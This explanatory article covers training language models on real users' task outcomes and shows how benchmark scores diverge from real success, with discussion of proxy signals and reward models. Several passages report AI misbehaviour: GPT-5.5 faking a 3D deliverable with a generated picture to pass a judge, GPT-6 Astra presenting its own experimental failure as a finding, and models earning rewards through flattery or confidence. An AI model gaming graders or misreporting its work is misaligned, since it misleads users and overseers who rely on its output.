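# Training Language Models on Real Users' Task Outcomes with Reinforcement Learning

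## What training on user outcomes means

Training on user outcomes means improving a language model, a program that writes text piece by piece, using evidence of whether its answers helped the people who asked for them. Suppose a programmer asks a coding assistant to fix a bug that makes an online shop charge some customers twice. The assistant reads the code, changes eleven lines and reports that the bug is gone. The company that runs the assistant wants to know whether the report is true, and can check in several ways.

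It can run tests that were hidden from the assistant and count how many pass, which is how benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks with known answers) score coding models. It can record a thumbs-up, a sign that the programmer was satisfied when they clicked. It can measure engagement by whether the programmer keeps chatting. Or it can check a week later whether the eleven lines are still in the codebase. This last check provides an outcome signal, which is evidence from use that the task succeeded or failed.

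All four signals can easily mislead. The tests can pass while the double charge continues, because nobody wrote a test for the discount code that triggers it. The programmer may click thumbs-up on a confident explanation before running anything. A long conversation might mean that the programmer has moved on to the next job, or is complaining about the same bug for the fourth time. Survival for a week is better evidence, since the shop has been taking payments in the meantime, but a team may also leave a bad patch in place because no one has noticed the problem, or delete a good one when it redesigns the payment page. Any of the four becomes a proxy once the company uses it in place of the success it cares about. The chatting and the surviving code are also implicit feedback, which is behaviour that reveals a user's judgement without anyone asking for a rating.

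### How a reward changes a model

A language model acquires most of its abilities in pretraining, when developers adjust its weights (the billions of numbers inside it) so that it more accurately predicts each next token, a word or a fragment of one, in a very large body of text. A model fresh from pretraining may continue a bug report convincingly without fixing the bug. Developers then turn the model into an assistant through post-training, which usually begins by training it to imitate good example answers that somebody has to supply. Reinforcement learning needs only a score for each of the model's attempts. A person or a program scores them, and training makes the better attempts more likely. The company can therefore train the model on a fix for the double charge without knowing the right fix beforehand, as long as it knows that the model's fix held up.

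The model under training is the policy, a rule that gives each possible output a probability. One complete attempt, from the programmer's request through every file read and every edit to the final message, is a rollout. The reward is a number attached to the rollout, say 1 if the lines survive the week and 0 if they do not, and training tries to raise it on average. The usual method follows the policy gradient. *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval using REINFORCE with Multi-Step Off-Policy Correction* (2026) gives its classic form, called REINFORCE, which in slightly simplified notation is:

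$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{\xi\sim\pi_\theta}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^{t}R_t\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid x_t)\right]$$

Here θ stands for the weights, π_θ for the policy they produce, and J for the average reward that policy receives. The symbol ∇ gives the direction in which a small change to the weights raises a quantity fastest. The 𝔼 is an average over rollouts ξ that the policy itself generates, and the sum runs over the T steps of a rollout, numbered t. At each step, x is everything in the model's context (the request, the code, its own output so far) and a is its next action, which for a language model is usually one token. π(a | x) is the probability of that action, and log is the logarithm. R is the reward collected from step t onwards, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Following this gradient makes each step more probable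 in proportion to the reward that came after it.

When rewards are 0 or 1, multiplying by the raw reward R means that a failed rollout contributes nothing to the update, so training doesn't push the model away from it. Practitioners therefore usually replace R with the advantage, which is the rollout's reward minus the expected reward. If the assistant attempts the fix four times and succeeds once, the average reward of 0.25 serves as the expected reward. Training then makes the successful attempt more likely, because its advantage is 0.75, and the failed attempts less likely, because theirs is −0.25. In a live product, the programmer normally sees only one attempt, so the company has to estimate the expected reward another way.

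The formula also assumes on-policy data, meaning rollouts from the version of the model that the developers are updating. Logs from an older version don't meet this assumption, and using them uncorrected can lead to much worse choices. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes a simulation with ten items worth 1 to 10 points, where the old policy mostly showed the worst ones. A learner that ignored the mismatch ended up choosing each item in proportion to its reward times how often the old policy had shown it. It chose middling items most often and the best item about 4.5% of the time, the same as the worst. The standard correction multiplies each logged step by the ratio of its probability under the new policy to its probability under the old one, and with it the learner found the best item. People who work on language models often use "on-policy" more loosely.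 In *Preference Data*, Lambert counts data as on-policy if it comes from the current family of models.

Waiting a week for every score is slow, so developers often train a reward model, a separate model that predicts the reward an output would receive. After training on enough past patches, each labelled by whether it survived, it can estimate in a second whether a new patch would survive. Its estimates are reliable only for patches like those it was trained on, and reinforcement learning moves the policy towards whatever scores well, including outputs that score well by mistake. A KL penalty limits this drift by subtracting from the reward an amount that grows as the policy departs from the starting model. For one output, the departure is the logarithm of the ratio of its probability under the policy to its probability under the starting model. If the policy makes a patch twice as likely,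 the value is log 2, about 0.69. The average of this quantity over the policy's own outputs is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which gives the penalty its name, and a coefficient sets the penalty's strength. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, used such penalties when they trained a Meta chatbot on its users' reactions.

### Who or what supplies the reward

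Much of the style of chat assistants comes from the judgments of paid raters. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a rater reads two answers to the same request and marks the better one, and a reward model learns from many such choices. The labour is expensive. Lambert puts a smaller contract at roughly $500,000, with weekly deliveries over about six weeks. Raters compare answers under written instructions, and a competent rater can see that one of two patches for the double charge ignores half the request. But the rater does not run the shop and judges the patches before either has had any consequences. Both patches may be failures, in which case the rater only picks the less wrong one. Raters also tend to prefer answers that are long, use certain formatting or agree with them, and a model can learn these preferences.

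An automatic checker instead applies a rule, such as that code must pass its tests, that a final number must match the known answer, or, in an example of Lambert's, that every sentence of a poem about a goldfish must start with the letter g. These checks are consistent and take few resources, and developers can run them on millions of rollouts. But they cover only what somebody wrote down in advance, so a test suite would not detect that the programmer meant a different double charge, or that colleagues will find the patch impossible to maintain.

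Users in production know what they meant, and they live with the result. Han and colleagues list some of the signals they give: a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, the tone of the next message, whether the conversation continues, and whether the person comes back the next day. But most users give no explicit feedback, and users don't know everything about the result. A programmer cannot see the security hole that an assistant's patch has opened, and never learns of the better patch that the assistant did not propose. In 2022 Interconnects' *RLHF, 'online' ML systems, and RL going mainstream* ranked paid feedback above direct interaction with users in quality and below it in quantity. That seems right about how clean a single label is. It does not settle which label better reflects whether a bug was fixed, because a user who has run the code for a week has information that no rater can have.

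### Before 2024

Researchers were using task completion as a reward more than two decades ago. *Optimizing Dialogue Management with Reinforcement Learning* (Singh, Litman and colleagues, 2002) describes NJFun, a spoken system that told telephone callers about things to do in New Jersey. At 42 points in a conversation, NJFun had two options, such as asking an open question or a narrow one, or confirming what the caller had said or moving on, which allowed 2⁴² policies. It first chose at random through 311 calls. A call earned +1 if NJFun searched its database for exactly the activity, place and time of day in the caller's task, and −1 otherwise. The researchers computed the best policy from these records and tested it in 124 calls with new callers.

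Completion rose from 52% to 64%, just short of the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.059). Callers' average verdict, on a scale from −1 to 1, went from 0.18 to 0.11, a change well within chance, and none of the other survey answers changed significantly. Completion rose from 46% to 69% on callers' third to sixth tasks but fell from 66% to 55% on their first two, a drop that may be noise. The method looks somewhat better in this comparison because the baseline system made random choices. Its advantage over the best of five conventional hand-designed policies, whose results the team estimated from the training calls, was not significant.

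NJFun's reward was so clear because its callers were AT&T employees working through six set tasks. The experimenters had written down beforehand what each caller was to ask for, so they could tell whether a call had succeeded. The company behind the coding assistant can't check success this way because it has no such list for its users.

In 1997, *PARADISE*, by Walker, Litman and colleagues, proposed scoring dialogues by task success minus penalties for things like extra turns and repairs, with weights set by how well each measure predicts users' reported satisfaction. Walker's *An Application of Reinforcement Learning to Dialogue Strategy Selection* (2000) used such a score as the reward for ELVIS, a system that read people their email over the phone. Walker combined several measures because each one alone leaves out something essential. Satisfaction does not show whether the system helped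 the user complete the task, and the effort a call takes depends on the task. The fitted formula, an early reward model, gave a weight of 0.54 to speech recognition and 0.27 to callers' own belief that they had finished, and it explained 39% of the variation in satisfaction. It also gave a positive weight, 0.15, to the share of utterances that the system rejected as unintelligible, so a policy that rejected more of what callers said would have scored higher, other things being equal. ELVIS had little room to exploit this because it could choose only among a handful of prompts, but a model that can write anything has much more. After ELVIS was trained on 219 calls, satisfaction rose significantly in a test of 18 calls by six people.

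Recommender systems applied the approach to very large audiences, with a much less informative reward. *A Contextual-Bandit Approach to Personalized News Article Recommendation* (Li, Chu and colleagues, 2010) describes an algorithm that chose stories for Yahoo's front page. Its reward was 1 for a click and 0 for no click, so the expected reward was the click-through rate. In a replay of logged random traffic, not in live use, it got 12.5% more clicks than an algorithm that ignored who the reader was. The reward did not measure whether readers were glad they had clicked. Li and colleagues also stressed that the system observes no reward for articles it did not show. Similarly, a user who sees only one patch can't compare it with another, as a rater who sees two can. Interconnects reported that by 2022 ByteDance had described a recommender that updated itself from user actions in real time.

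Meta tried to apply the idea to open conversation. In August 2022 it put a chatbot on a public website to learn from the people who talked to it. *BlenderBot 3* (2022) describes retraining the bot in large successive batches, with no live updates. Xu, Ju and colleagues (2023) then used the conversations to build the bot's successor, BlenderBot 3x, in *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions*. About 30% of participants were hostile or were trying to trick the bot. The other users' ratings were informative but rough. Paid crowdworkers judged 92% of the replies that these users had liked to be good, compared with 85% of the replies that the users had left unrated. But the crowdworkers also approved of 54% of the replies that the users had marked as nonsensical.

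A reward model trained only on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings reached 80.7% accuracy, compared with 88.8% for one trained on crowdworkers' labels and 89.2% for one trained on both after filtering out unreliable users. The comparison favours the crowdworkers' labels, since the test items were ones on which three annotators agreed. The team trained the chatbot with Cringe loss rather than a policy gradient. This method raises the probability of replies labelled good and lowers that of tokens in replies labelled bad. Crowdworkers rated 94.4% of the new model's replies good, up from 85.3%, and the public gave a thumbs-up to 3.47%, up from 2.12%. The agreement between the two groups is some evidence that the replies improved. Neither figure measures whether users completed a task, because most of these conversations didn't involve one.

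### The argument from experience

The best-known general argument for this kind of training came two years later, in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*. Silver and Sutton (2025) argue that models can improve only so far by learning from human text and human ratings. When raters judge an action before its consequences are known, which Silver and Sutton call prejudgement, a model that depends on their ratings cannot discover strategies they fail to appreciate. Silver and Sutton propose using grounded reward, a signal that comes from the environment after the action. Users can also provide this signal. For example, someone who has eaten a cake can report whether it was tasty, which is better evidence than an expert's opinion of the recipe.

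When feedback is given matters more here than who gives it. A programmer who clicks thumbs-up before running a patch is predicting whether it will work, as a paid rater would. If the programmer clicks a week later, after using the patch, the rating is based on how well it worked.

Silver and Sutton propose that general assistants use a reward function that adapts to each user. A neural network takes in the user's goal and signals from the world and returns a single number. For "improve my fitness", it might combine heart rate, sleep and steps. The user's reported satisfaction then corrects the network when it combines the signals badly. This assumes that measurable signals exist for what people want, that some combination of them remains accurate while a capable model optimises it, and that people notice and report when it does not. Silver and Sutton's main example, the theorem-proving system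 AlphaProof, started from about 100,000 human-made formal proofs and generated a hundred million more. It gives little support to these assumptions, because a formal proof checker defines success exactly. Their list of grounded signals also includes likes, visits and profit alongside exam results and error rates, and flattery can earn a like as easily as help can. Because the scheme relies on user satisfaction to correct the reward, a model that learns to flatter users also makes that correction unreliable. The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025 showed this danger. Silver and Sutton concede that there is "no guarantee of perfect alignment" and that agents acting alone for long periods leave people fewer chances to intervene. These objections do not refute their argument against prejudgement, which establishes that consequences carry information that raters lack but does not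 settle which measured consequence a company should reward.

### The loop

Training repeats a cycle, either in large batches, as at Meta, or continuously in a live product, as at the code editor Cursor. The company deploys a checkpoint, a saved version of the model's weights, and programmers use it on their bugs. It then observes what they do with the answers, such as whether they accept the patch, whether they complain an hour later, and whether the eleven lines are still there after a week. It converts these observations into a reward for each rollout, either directly or through a reward model. This reward is a proxy for whether the bug was fixed. Finally, the company updates the policy to make rollouts with a positive advantage more probable, with a KL penalty to keep the model near its starting point.

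Before release, the company checks the new checkpoint using measures that the training did not reward, such as hidden tests, a security review, or an A/B test, which randomly assigns users to the old or new version and compares what happens to their work. If the checkpoint passes, the company deploys it. Programmers then respond to a different assistant, which makes different mistakes, so the feedback on the old one begins to go out of date.

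## How benchmark scores and task outcomes come apart

A company has little reason to build this loop if its benchmark scores already track what happens to its users, so it first needs to find out whether they do. Suppose the coding assistant passes 80% of the tasks in a benchmark, but only half of the patches it writes for customers are still in place a week later. Four things could explain the gap. The benchmark's tasks may differ from the customers' tasks. Its grader may apply a different standard from theirs. Customers have to give the assistant information and then act on its answer, and the benchmark includes neither step. Finally, the benchmark stays the same for years, so developers can train towards it.

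These causes need different remedies, only some of which involve user outcomes. A team can tell the causes apart by changing one part of the evaluation at a time, and the most informative published studies do roughly that.

### The grader's standard

SWE-bench Verified, long the best-known coding benchmark, consists of 500 reported problems from twelve open-source projects. For each problem, a model gets the report and the code and writes a patch. An automated grader then runs tests taken from the fix that the project originally accepted. The maintainers who decide what enters a project's official code look at more than tests before they merge a patch.

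In *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, compared the benchmark's automated grader with the judgment of project maintainers. Four active maintainers of three SWE-bench projects reviewed 296 patches from five models, 265 of which had passed the automated grader. METR did not tell them whether a person or a model had written each patch. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had already merged and accepted only 68% of them, so part of any rejection rate reflects the individual reviewer's taste. METR therefore scaled the results so that a 68% acceptance rate scored 100% and a 34% rate scored 50%. On that scale, the maintainers' scores averaged 24 percentage points below the automated grader's, compared with 35 points without the adjustment.

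Some of the rejected patches left the problem unsolved or broke other code, failures the tests had missed. Others worked but were verbose or ignored the project's conventions, which the tests do not measure. This gap matters for training on test results. Claude 4 Opus clearly improved on Claude 3.7 Sonnet's benchmark score, but the share of patches that satisfied both the tests and the maintainers barely rose. On many problems where the older model had failed the tests, the newer model's patch passed them and the maintainer objected only to its quality.

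The study gives much stronger evidence that a gap exists than that it is widening. METR estimated that acceptance by maintainers was rising 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores. When METR included only the models that led the field at their release, the difference fell to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. Each model had a single attempt, whereas a human contributor revises a patch after comments, and METR thinks better prompting could resolve many of the maintainers' complaints. The models date from mid-2024 to late 2025.

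*Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark that tests newer models directly against maintainers' standards. More than twenty open-source developers wrote its 150 tasks for projects they maintain, spending over 40 hours on each task. Lu, Pan and colleagues work for Cognition, which sells the coding agent Devin. A patch scores zero if it fails any criterion for which a maintainer would reject it. Otherwise, its score is a weighted sum of rubric items such as test quality, scope and style. In June 2026 the best model, Claude Opus 4.8, scored 51.8% on the full set, 34.3% on the hardest hundred tasks and 13.4% on the hardest fifty.

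The 13.4% is a score on fifty tasks that Cognition selected for difficulty, so it doesn't measure how far tests mislead, although people quote it that way. Measuring that takes two verdicts on the same patches, which METR had. Scores are also rising quickly. Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic launched a day after the benchmark appeared, reached 29.3% on the hardest fifty, according to Vellum's *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5 Benchmarks Explained*. On a revised version of the hundred-task set, Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) gives 53.3% for GPT-6 Astra and 50.9% for Claude Fable 5.1. The revision prevents a direct comparison with the June scores, but the best model in that table still scored only a little over 50%.

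Lu and colleagues also give a figure for the accuracy of their grading, but they describe it in two different ways. In one place, they report 81% fewer false positives (bad patches that the grader accepts) than SWE-Bench Pro, a harder relative of SWE-bench Verified. In another, the 81% covers both false positives and false negatives, and the comparison is with several benchmarks.

Having a model imitate human judges is cheaper than using the judges themselves, but it can fail, as it did on the Remote Labor Index, a benchmark of real freelance projects. The benchmark's headline figure is the share of projects in which human evaluators find the AI's work at least as good as a professional's. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes an automated judge that opens the files and decides whether a client would accept them. The judge's developers tuned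 one threshold so that its acceptance rate on four earlier models matched the human rate of 3.3%, then applied it to two new models. It accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's work and 18.8% of Claude Opus 4.8's, while human evaluators accepted 6.25% and 8.33%, respectively.

One of GPT-5.5's deliverables suggests why. The client wanted a 3D model of a redesigned bathroom and a photorealistic picture rendered from that model. GPT-5.5 delivered an untextured, misshapen model and an attractive picture made with an image generator. A judge that cannot use the 3D software can evaluate only the picture. Reinforcement learning against such a judge would make fake pictures more common.

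### The tasks

Even perfect grading covers only the tasks in the benchmark, and benchmark builders favour tasks with complete instructions and a result they can check, whereas customers write less. Lu and colleagues made FrontierCode's task descriptions about a third as long as SWE-Bench Pro's because they want the model to infer what the maintainer intends. A shop owner who types "some people are getting charged twice" leaves even more to infer. The product around the model can also affect outcomes. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) concerns the difference between the programming interface evaluators use and the chatbot the public uses.

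Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, tested six models on eleven tasks from its own staff's work, from making graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). The two highest-scoring models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the rubric items that Epoch would apply to an employee. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), who report this result in *We tried to automate Epoch*, count 65% as a failed task because someone still has to find and fix each fault.

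The models did better at coding and data analysis than at work that calls for judgement. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra allowed the models it was studying too few tokens, so that 22% of the runs returned no answer, and then presented the missing answers as a key finding about those models. A test that checks whether the experiment's code runs would not catch that. Epoch has since tried newer models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the two that lead its index of general capability. None of the six met its standard for employees, according to Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*

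In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) describe a general pattern, a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with easily verified results and on open-ended ones. When they had agents attempt open-ended AI research, expert reviewers rejected the resulting papers. Such a gap is likely if developers train mostly on rewards that a program can check, but neither the rejected papers nor Epoch's rubrics establish that this is the cause. If it is, evidence from users becomes more attractive, because users can judge qualities that a test suite can't, such as whether a chart is cluttered.

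### The person who asks and acts

A benchmark usually gives the model a complete question and grades the reply. In real use, a person decides what to mention, reads the answer and acts on it. *ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025) tested the effect of this human involvement using questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam that covers many school and professional subjects. Two models answered 396 questions directly, and people answered the same questions by talking with one of the models, producing 7,336 conversations. The model's accuracy alone did not predict the accuracy of the person and model together, and the two differed significantly in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. Both conditions used the same questions and answer key, so differences in the task or the grading cannot explain the result. The set-up was still easier than ordinary use, because participants started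 with a well-written question.

The results were worse for medical advice. In *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions* (2025), Bean, Payne and colleagues at Oxford gave 1,298 people in the United Kingdom written scenarios in which someone falls ill, and asked them what might be wrong and what to do about it, such as call an ambulance or see a family doctor. They randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever source they would normally use. When given the scenarios directly, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right level of care in 56.3%. People using those models did so in less than 34.5% and less than 44.2% of cases, no better than the group without them. Some had left out symptoms, and some had not followed a correct suggestion from the model. All three models date from 2024. A newer model might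 ask for the missing symptoms, but a test that supplies the full case would not measure whether it does.

The arithmetic explains how a very good score can produce a mediocre result. The figures in this example are illustrative. Suppose the model is right 90% of the time when it has full information, users supply that information 70% of the time, and they act on a right answer 80% of the time. Then about half of all tasks succeed:

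$$0.9\times0.7\times0.8=0.504$$

A higher score on a benchmark with complete questions improves only the 0.9.

| Change | Right with full information | User supplies the information | User acts on a right answer | Tasks that succeed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 70% | 80% | 50% |
| Half as many errors on the benchmark | 95% | 70% | 80% | 53% |
| Perfect benchmark score | 100% | 70% | 80% | 56% |
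| Model asks for missing details | 90% | 85% | 80% | 61% |
| Model explains the answer better | 90% | 70% | 90% | 57% |

Halving the model's errors would be a major advance on a leaderboard, but in this example it makes fewer than three more tasks in a hundred succeed. Asking for missing details helps four times as much and doesn't change the benchmark score. This calculation assumes that a task always fails when information is missing. If the model guessed right on a third of the incomplete requests, 58% of tasks would succeed before either improvement. A more capable model would probably guess better, so improvements that raise the benchmark score can also reduce failures from missing information.

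The main attraction of training on outcomes is that a reward for completed tasks rises when any of the three factors improves. Rewarding only the last step would be dangerous, because a model can get more users to act on its answers by sounding more confident, and they will then act on the wrong answers too.

Capable models can also fail to help professionals. METR's *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025) randomly assigned whether sixteen developers could use AI tools on each of 246 tasks in projects they knew well. The developers took 19% longer when they could use the tools, mostly the editor Cursor running Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. They had expected to save 24% of their time, and afterwards they still believed they had saved 20%. METR points out that leading models at the time could complete 40–52% of the issues in SWE-bench Verified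 on their own.

The first trial measured that slowdown in early 2025. METR's follow-up, reported in February 2026, used newer tools and estimated that tasks took about 18% less time with AI for developers who returned from the first trial and 4% less for new recruits, although both estimates were compatible with no effect. METR thought the data understated the benefit because many developers had held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. Developers in the first trial misjudged their own speed, and that error may well persist even if the slowdown does not. It directly affects how far a company can trust what users report.

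### Tests that developers train towards

A model's score on a fixed test can rise without a matching rise in ability because developers pick the checkpoint that scores best on the test, build practice tasks that resemble it, and sometimes accidentally include its questions in the pretraining text. Hong and colleagues compare this to teaching to the test when preparing a high school student for the SAT.

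Test questions that leak into training data can inflate a model's score. The clean way to measure this effect is to write a new test that matches the old one in everything but age. Zhang, Da and colleagues did this for a popular set of school arithmetic problems in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024). Some models lost up to 8 points on the new problems, and models that were better at reproducing the old test's questions tended to lose more. The effect was real, but the strongest models of the day lost little, so it cannot explain a large gap between benchmark scores and task outcomes in every model.

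Results without a matched test are harder to interpret. Terminal-Bench tests models on tasks they carry out through a computer's command line. On version 2.1, Cognition reports 92.8% for its own SWE-2, 91.4% for Claude Fable 5.1 and 89.9% for GPT-6 Astra. On Terminal-Bench 4, SWE-2 scores 27.3%, while the other two score 55.8% and 57.9%, respectively. This pattern could arise because SWE-2's training suited the older test unusually well or because version 2.1 had become too easy to separate good models from better ones, and the table is not enough to tell which.

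Flawed tests make the problem worse. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* notes that tests in open-source projects can be too strict because developers wrote them to validate one specific change. A correct patch for the double charge might fail because it names a function differently from the original fix. A model that remembers the original fix would pass, but remembering it wouldn't help a customer with a new bug.

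### What benchmarks still predict

Benchmarks are still useful despite these problems, and METR explicitly rejects the opposite reading of its results. A benchmark that misstates how well models perform can still rank them accurately. The automated judge that overstated the newest models' success on the Remote Labor Index ranked the models almost as people did, with a rank correlation of 0.90. That may be enough for a company that only has to choose between two models.

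Newer benchmarks are also much closer to real work. The Remote Labor Index has 240 projects in 23 fields, which take humans a median of 11.5 hours each, according to 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese news report. When the index appeared in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. By July 2026, Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8%. Some of the rise comes from better set-ups, which customers benefit from too. For the July results, the Center for AI Safety added a second agent that criticises each deliverable and sends it back for revision, and allowed each project up to 24 hours and a budget of $50 or $150.

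This progress is hard to reconcile with the simplest version of the idea that the gap is growing. Much of the index is design, architecture and video work, which no program can check, yet the top score rose about sixfold in less than a year. These projects do, however, come with a written brief and all the necessary files. The harder step for models may be from fully specified work to work that nobody has fully specified, whether or not a program can check the result. Brand and Burnham (2026) take a similar view of three such benchmarks in *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?* They expect progress on the benchmarks to correlate with real usefulness, but they think the tasks are too self-contained for a high score to mean that a model could do the whole job.

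Higher benchmark scores sometimes do lead to better task outcomes. Hong and colleagues removed a basic charting task from Epoch's test because Claude Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work. After the model's earlier gains on the task, a person still had to fix each chart. Output for this kind of work suddenly becomes much more useful when it no longer needs repair, and the average score can rise for a long time before then.

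### Finding the cause in a product

The maker of the coding assistant can run the same comparisons on its own traffic. It samples a few hundred recent requests from customers who have agreed to this and has experienced engineers judge the assistant's patches without seeing the test results. Where the tests and the engineers disagree, the error is in the grader. The company then reruns the failed requests with details that customers mentioned only later, such as that the double charge happens only with a discount code. Any improvement shows how much the missing information lowered the results. The company also counts the patches that engineers approved but customers never used, to see how much good work goes unused. It tests the assistant on new problems in the style of the old benchmark to check whether training has inflated the benchmark score. If a gap remains after all this, the customers'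 tasks are probably harder than the benchmark's or of a different kind.

A company can address two of these findings without training on users. If its grader is lenient, it can write better tests or a rubric, and if its benchmark is stale, it can replace it with its own, such as Cursor's CursorBench. If the benchmark's tasks differ from users' tasks, the company can often copy the real tasks into a private training set, provided someone can define a good result.

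Performance lost when a person works with a model is harder to reproduce in a laboratory, though simulated users can be used. After Chang and colleagues trained a simulator on part of their data, the correlation between its estimates and the accuracy of real users working with a model rose by more than 20 points on questions it had not seen. But a simulator learns from recorded conversations with particular models, and a simulated shop owner has no payments to lose if the patch is wrong. To measure these losses, the company needs evidence from its actual customers, and it has to decide which of their actions should count as success.

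## Choosing a user signal that tracks success

The maker of the coding assistant should first write down what it would count as success if it could observe everything. For the double charge, success might mean that no customer pays twice in the following month, the patch breaks nothing else and the team can maintain it. Nobody can check all this for every request, so the company needs a proxy that its product can log.

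Before training starts, the company lists the events it records or could record and rates each on five points: how often it occurs, how soon it arrives, how well it predicts real success, how easily the model can influence it without doing better work, and whose behaviour it leaves out. It compares the most promising signals with a judgement that takes more effort to obtain, such as an engineer's review, on a sample of tasks. It also ranks a few hundred existing outputs by each signal and reads the top-ranked ones, since training will produce more of whatever they have in common. It then decides which signals to reward and which to keep out of training as a check.

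### Rating the candidates

The ratings below are rough judgements, which a company should replace with its own data as it collects them.

| Signal | How often | How soon | How well it predicts success | How a model can raise it without better work | Whose behaviour it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptance | Every suggestion shown | Seconds | Weakly, because users decide before running the code | Shorter, fewer or more confident suggestions | People who take the idea and type it themselves |
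| Retained edits | Every accepted edit | Minutes to weeks | Fairly well, if someone runs the code | Harmless padding such as comments | Owners of abandoned projects |
| Repeated questions | Often in chat | Minutes | Fairly well for failure, poorly for success | Answers that make users give up | People who leave after one try |
| Complaints | Rarely | Minutes to days | Well for failure; their absence means little | Errors that are harder to see | Polite, hurried or inexpert users |
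| Ratings | A few answers in a hundred | Seconds | Moderately, for qualities visible at once | Flattery and confidence | The large majority who never rate |
| Resolved support cases | Nearly every case | Hours to days | Well if the customer confirms, poorly if silence counts | Making a human agent harder to reach | Customers who give up or phone instead |
| Purchases | Rarely | Minutes to weeks | Well for the sale, less well for the buyer's interests | Pressure and overselling | People who were right not to buy |
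| Return visits | Once or more per active user | Days to months | Weakly for any single answer | Unfinished work, or habit-forming chat | People whose problem is gone for good |

The choice of signal depends on the product. For example, Meta has used Love reactions for a chatbot and click-through rate for advertising text. The last two columns matter most because a company notices immediately when a signal is rare or slow, but can train on a misleading one for months.

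Silence is especially hard to interpret. *Control Models for In-IDE Code Completion* (2026) counts a suggestion as cancelled only if the programmer presses escape, clicks elsewhere or moves the cursor. A programmer who keeps typing may not have looked at it. In customer support, silence often counts as success. Intercom counts two kinds of resolution for Fin, its customer-service agent. A resolution is confirmed when the customer replies with something like "Ok thanks", and assumed when the customer neither replies in the negative nor asks for a human. A customer who gave up without replying is therefore counted as an assumed resolution. Intercom deducts the resolution if that customer reopens the conversation, but a post on its user forum, *Does anyone track whether customers come back on a different channel* (2026), raises the case of customers who return another way. Reporting the two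 counts separately at least gives a range, with the confirmed cases as a cautious estimate and the total as a generous one.

A signal can also lose its meaning while its definition stays the same. The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse* reports, citing figures from Cursor, that the share of developers who let Cursor's agents commit code (record it in the project's history) without a manual step rose from 10% to around 40% in a month. When nobody looks at a change before it is committed, its acceptance no longer reflects anyone's judgement.

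### GitHub Copilot's change of metric

GitHub Copilot shows suggested code in grey while a programmer types, and the programmer presses Tab to accept it. GitHub originally optimised the system for acceptance rate, the share of displayed suggestions that programmers accept.

Some evidence supported that choice. Ziegler, Kalliamvakou and colleagues (2022), in *Productivity Assessment of Neural Code Completion*, emailed a survey to 17,420 Copilot users and matched 2,047 replies to usage logs. Of the measures they tried, acceptance rate correlated best with how productive users felt, at 0.24. The share of accepted suggestions still unchanged after 30 seconds, or after two, five or ten minutes, correlated less strongly.

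That is a weak basis for a reward. A correlation of 0.24 accounts for about 6% of the variation between users, and ten minutes is too short for most bugs to appear. The survey also correlated two judgements by the same programmer, neither of which depended on whether the code worked. Such judgements can be wrong, as when developers in METR's first trial misjudged their own speed.

Later work on Copilot's logs found that choosing suggestions by predicted acceptance can favour short, incomplete ones. Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (*When to Show a Suggestion?*, 2023) trained a model on data from 535 programmers at Microsoft to predict whether a programmer would accept a suggestion. They then took correct solutions to 164 programming problems, truncated each at every possible token, and used the model to find the version programmers would be most likely to accept. Ideally, this would be the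 complete solution. But when the prompt included at least one line of code, the top-scoring version ended within the first fifth of the solution for more than 60 problems, and was a single token for at least 40. This is probably because the first line of a suggestion is more often right than the whole suggestion. Copilot's own filtering may also contribute to the bias, since the model was trained only on suggestions that passed the filter and were shown to programmers.

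A product can also raise its acceptance rate by showing fewer suggestions. Mozannar and colleagues calculated that a filter could hide 52.9% of suggestions, 91.3% of which programmers would have rejected. Suppose Copilot makes 1,000 suggestions and programmers accept 225, the rate in their test data. The filter hides 529, including about 46 that programmers would have accepted. That leaves 179 acceptances out of 471, so the rate rises from 22.5% to 38% while programmers lose a fifth of the suggestions they wanted. The published estimate of the new rate is 45.6%, which Mozannar and colleagues expected to be too high. The filter may still be worthwhile because reading bad suggestions takes time. Mozannar and colleagues define a suggestion's value as the time it saves minus the time spent waiting for, checking and editing it, but they could not estimate those times well enough to use them.

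GitHub eventually reached a similar view of acceptance. *The road to better completions* explains that focusing heavily on acceptance rate could favour many short, simple suggestions, which did not match what developers needed. GitHub therefore added accepted-and-retained characters, which counts how much of the suggested text stays in the code, and other measures such as whether suggestions interrupt the programmer's flow. It reports that a new model produced 20% more accepted-and-retained characters and a 12% higher acceptance rate.

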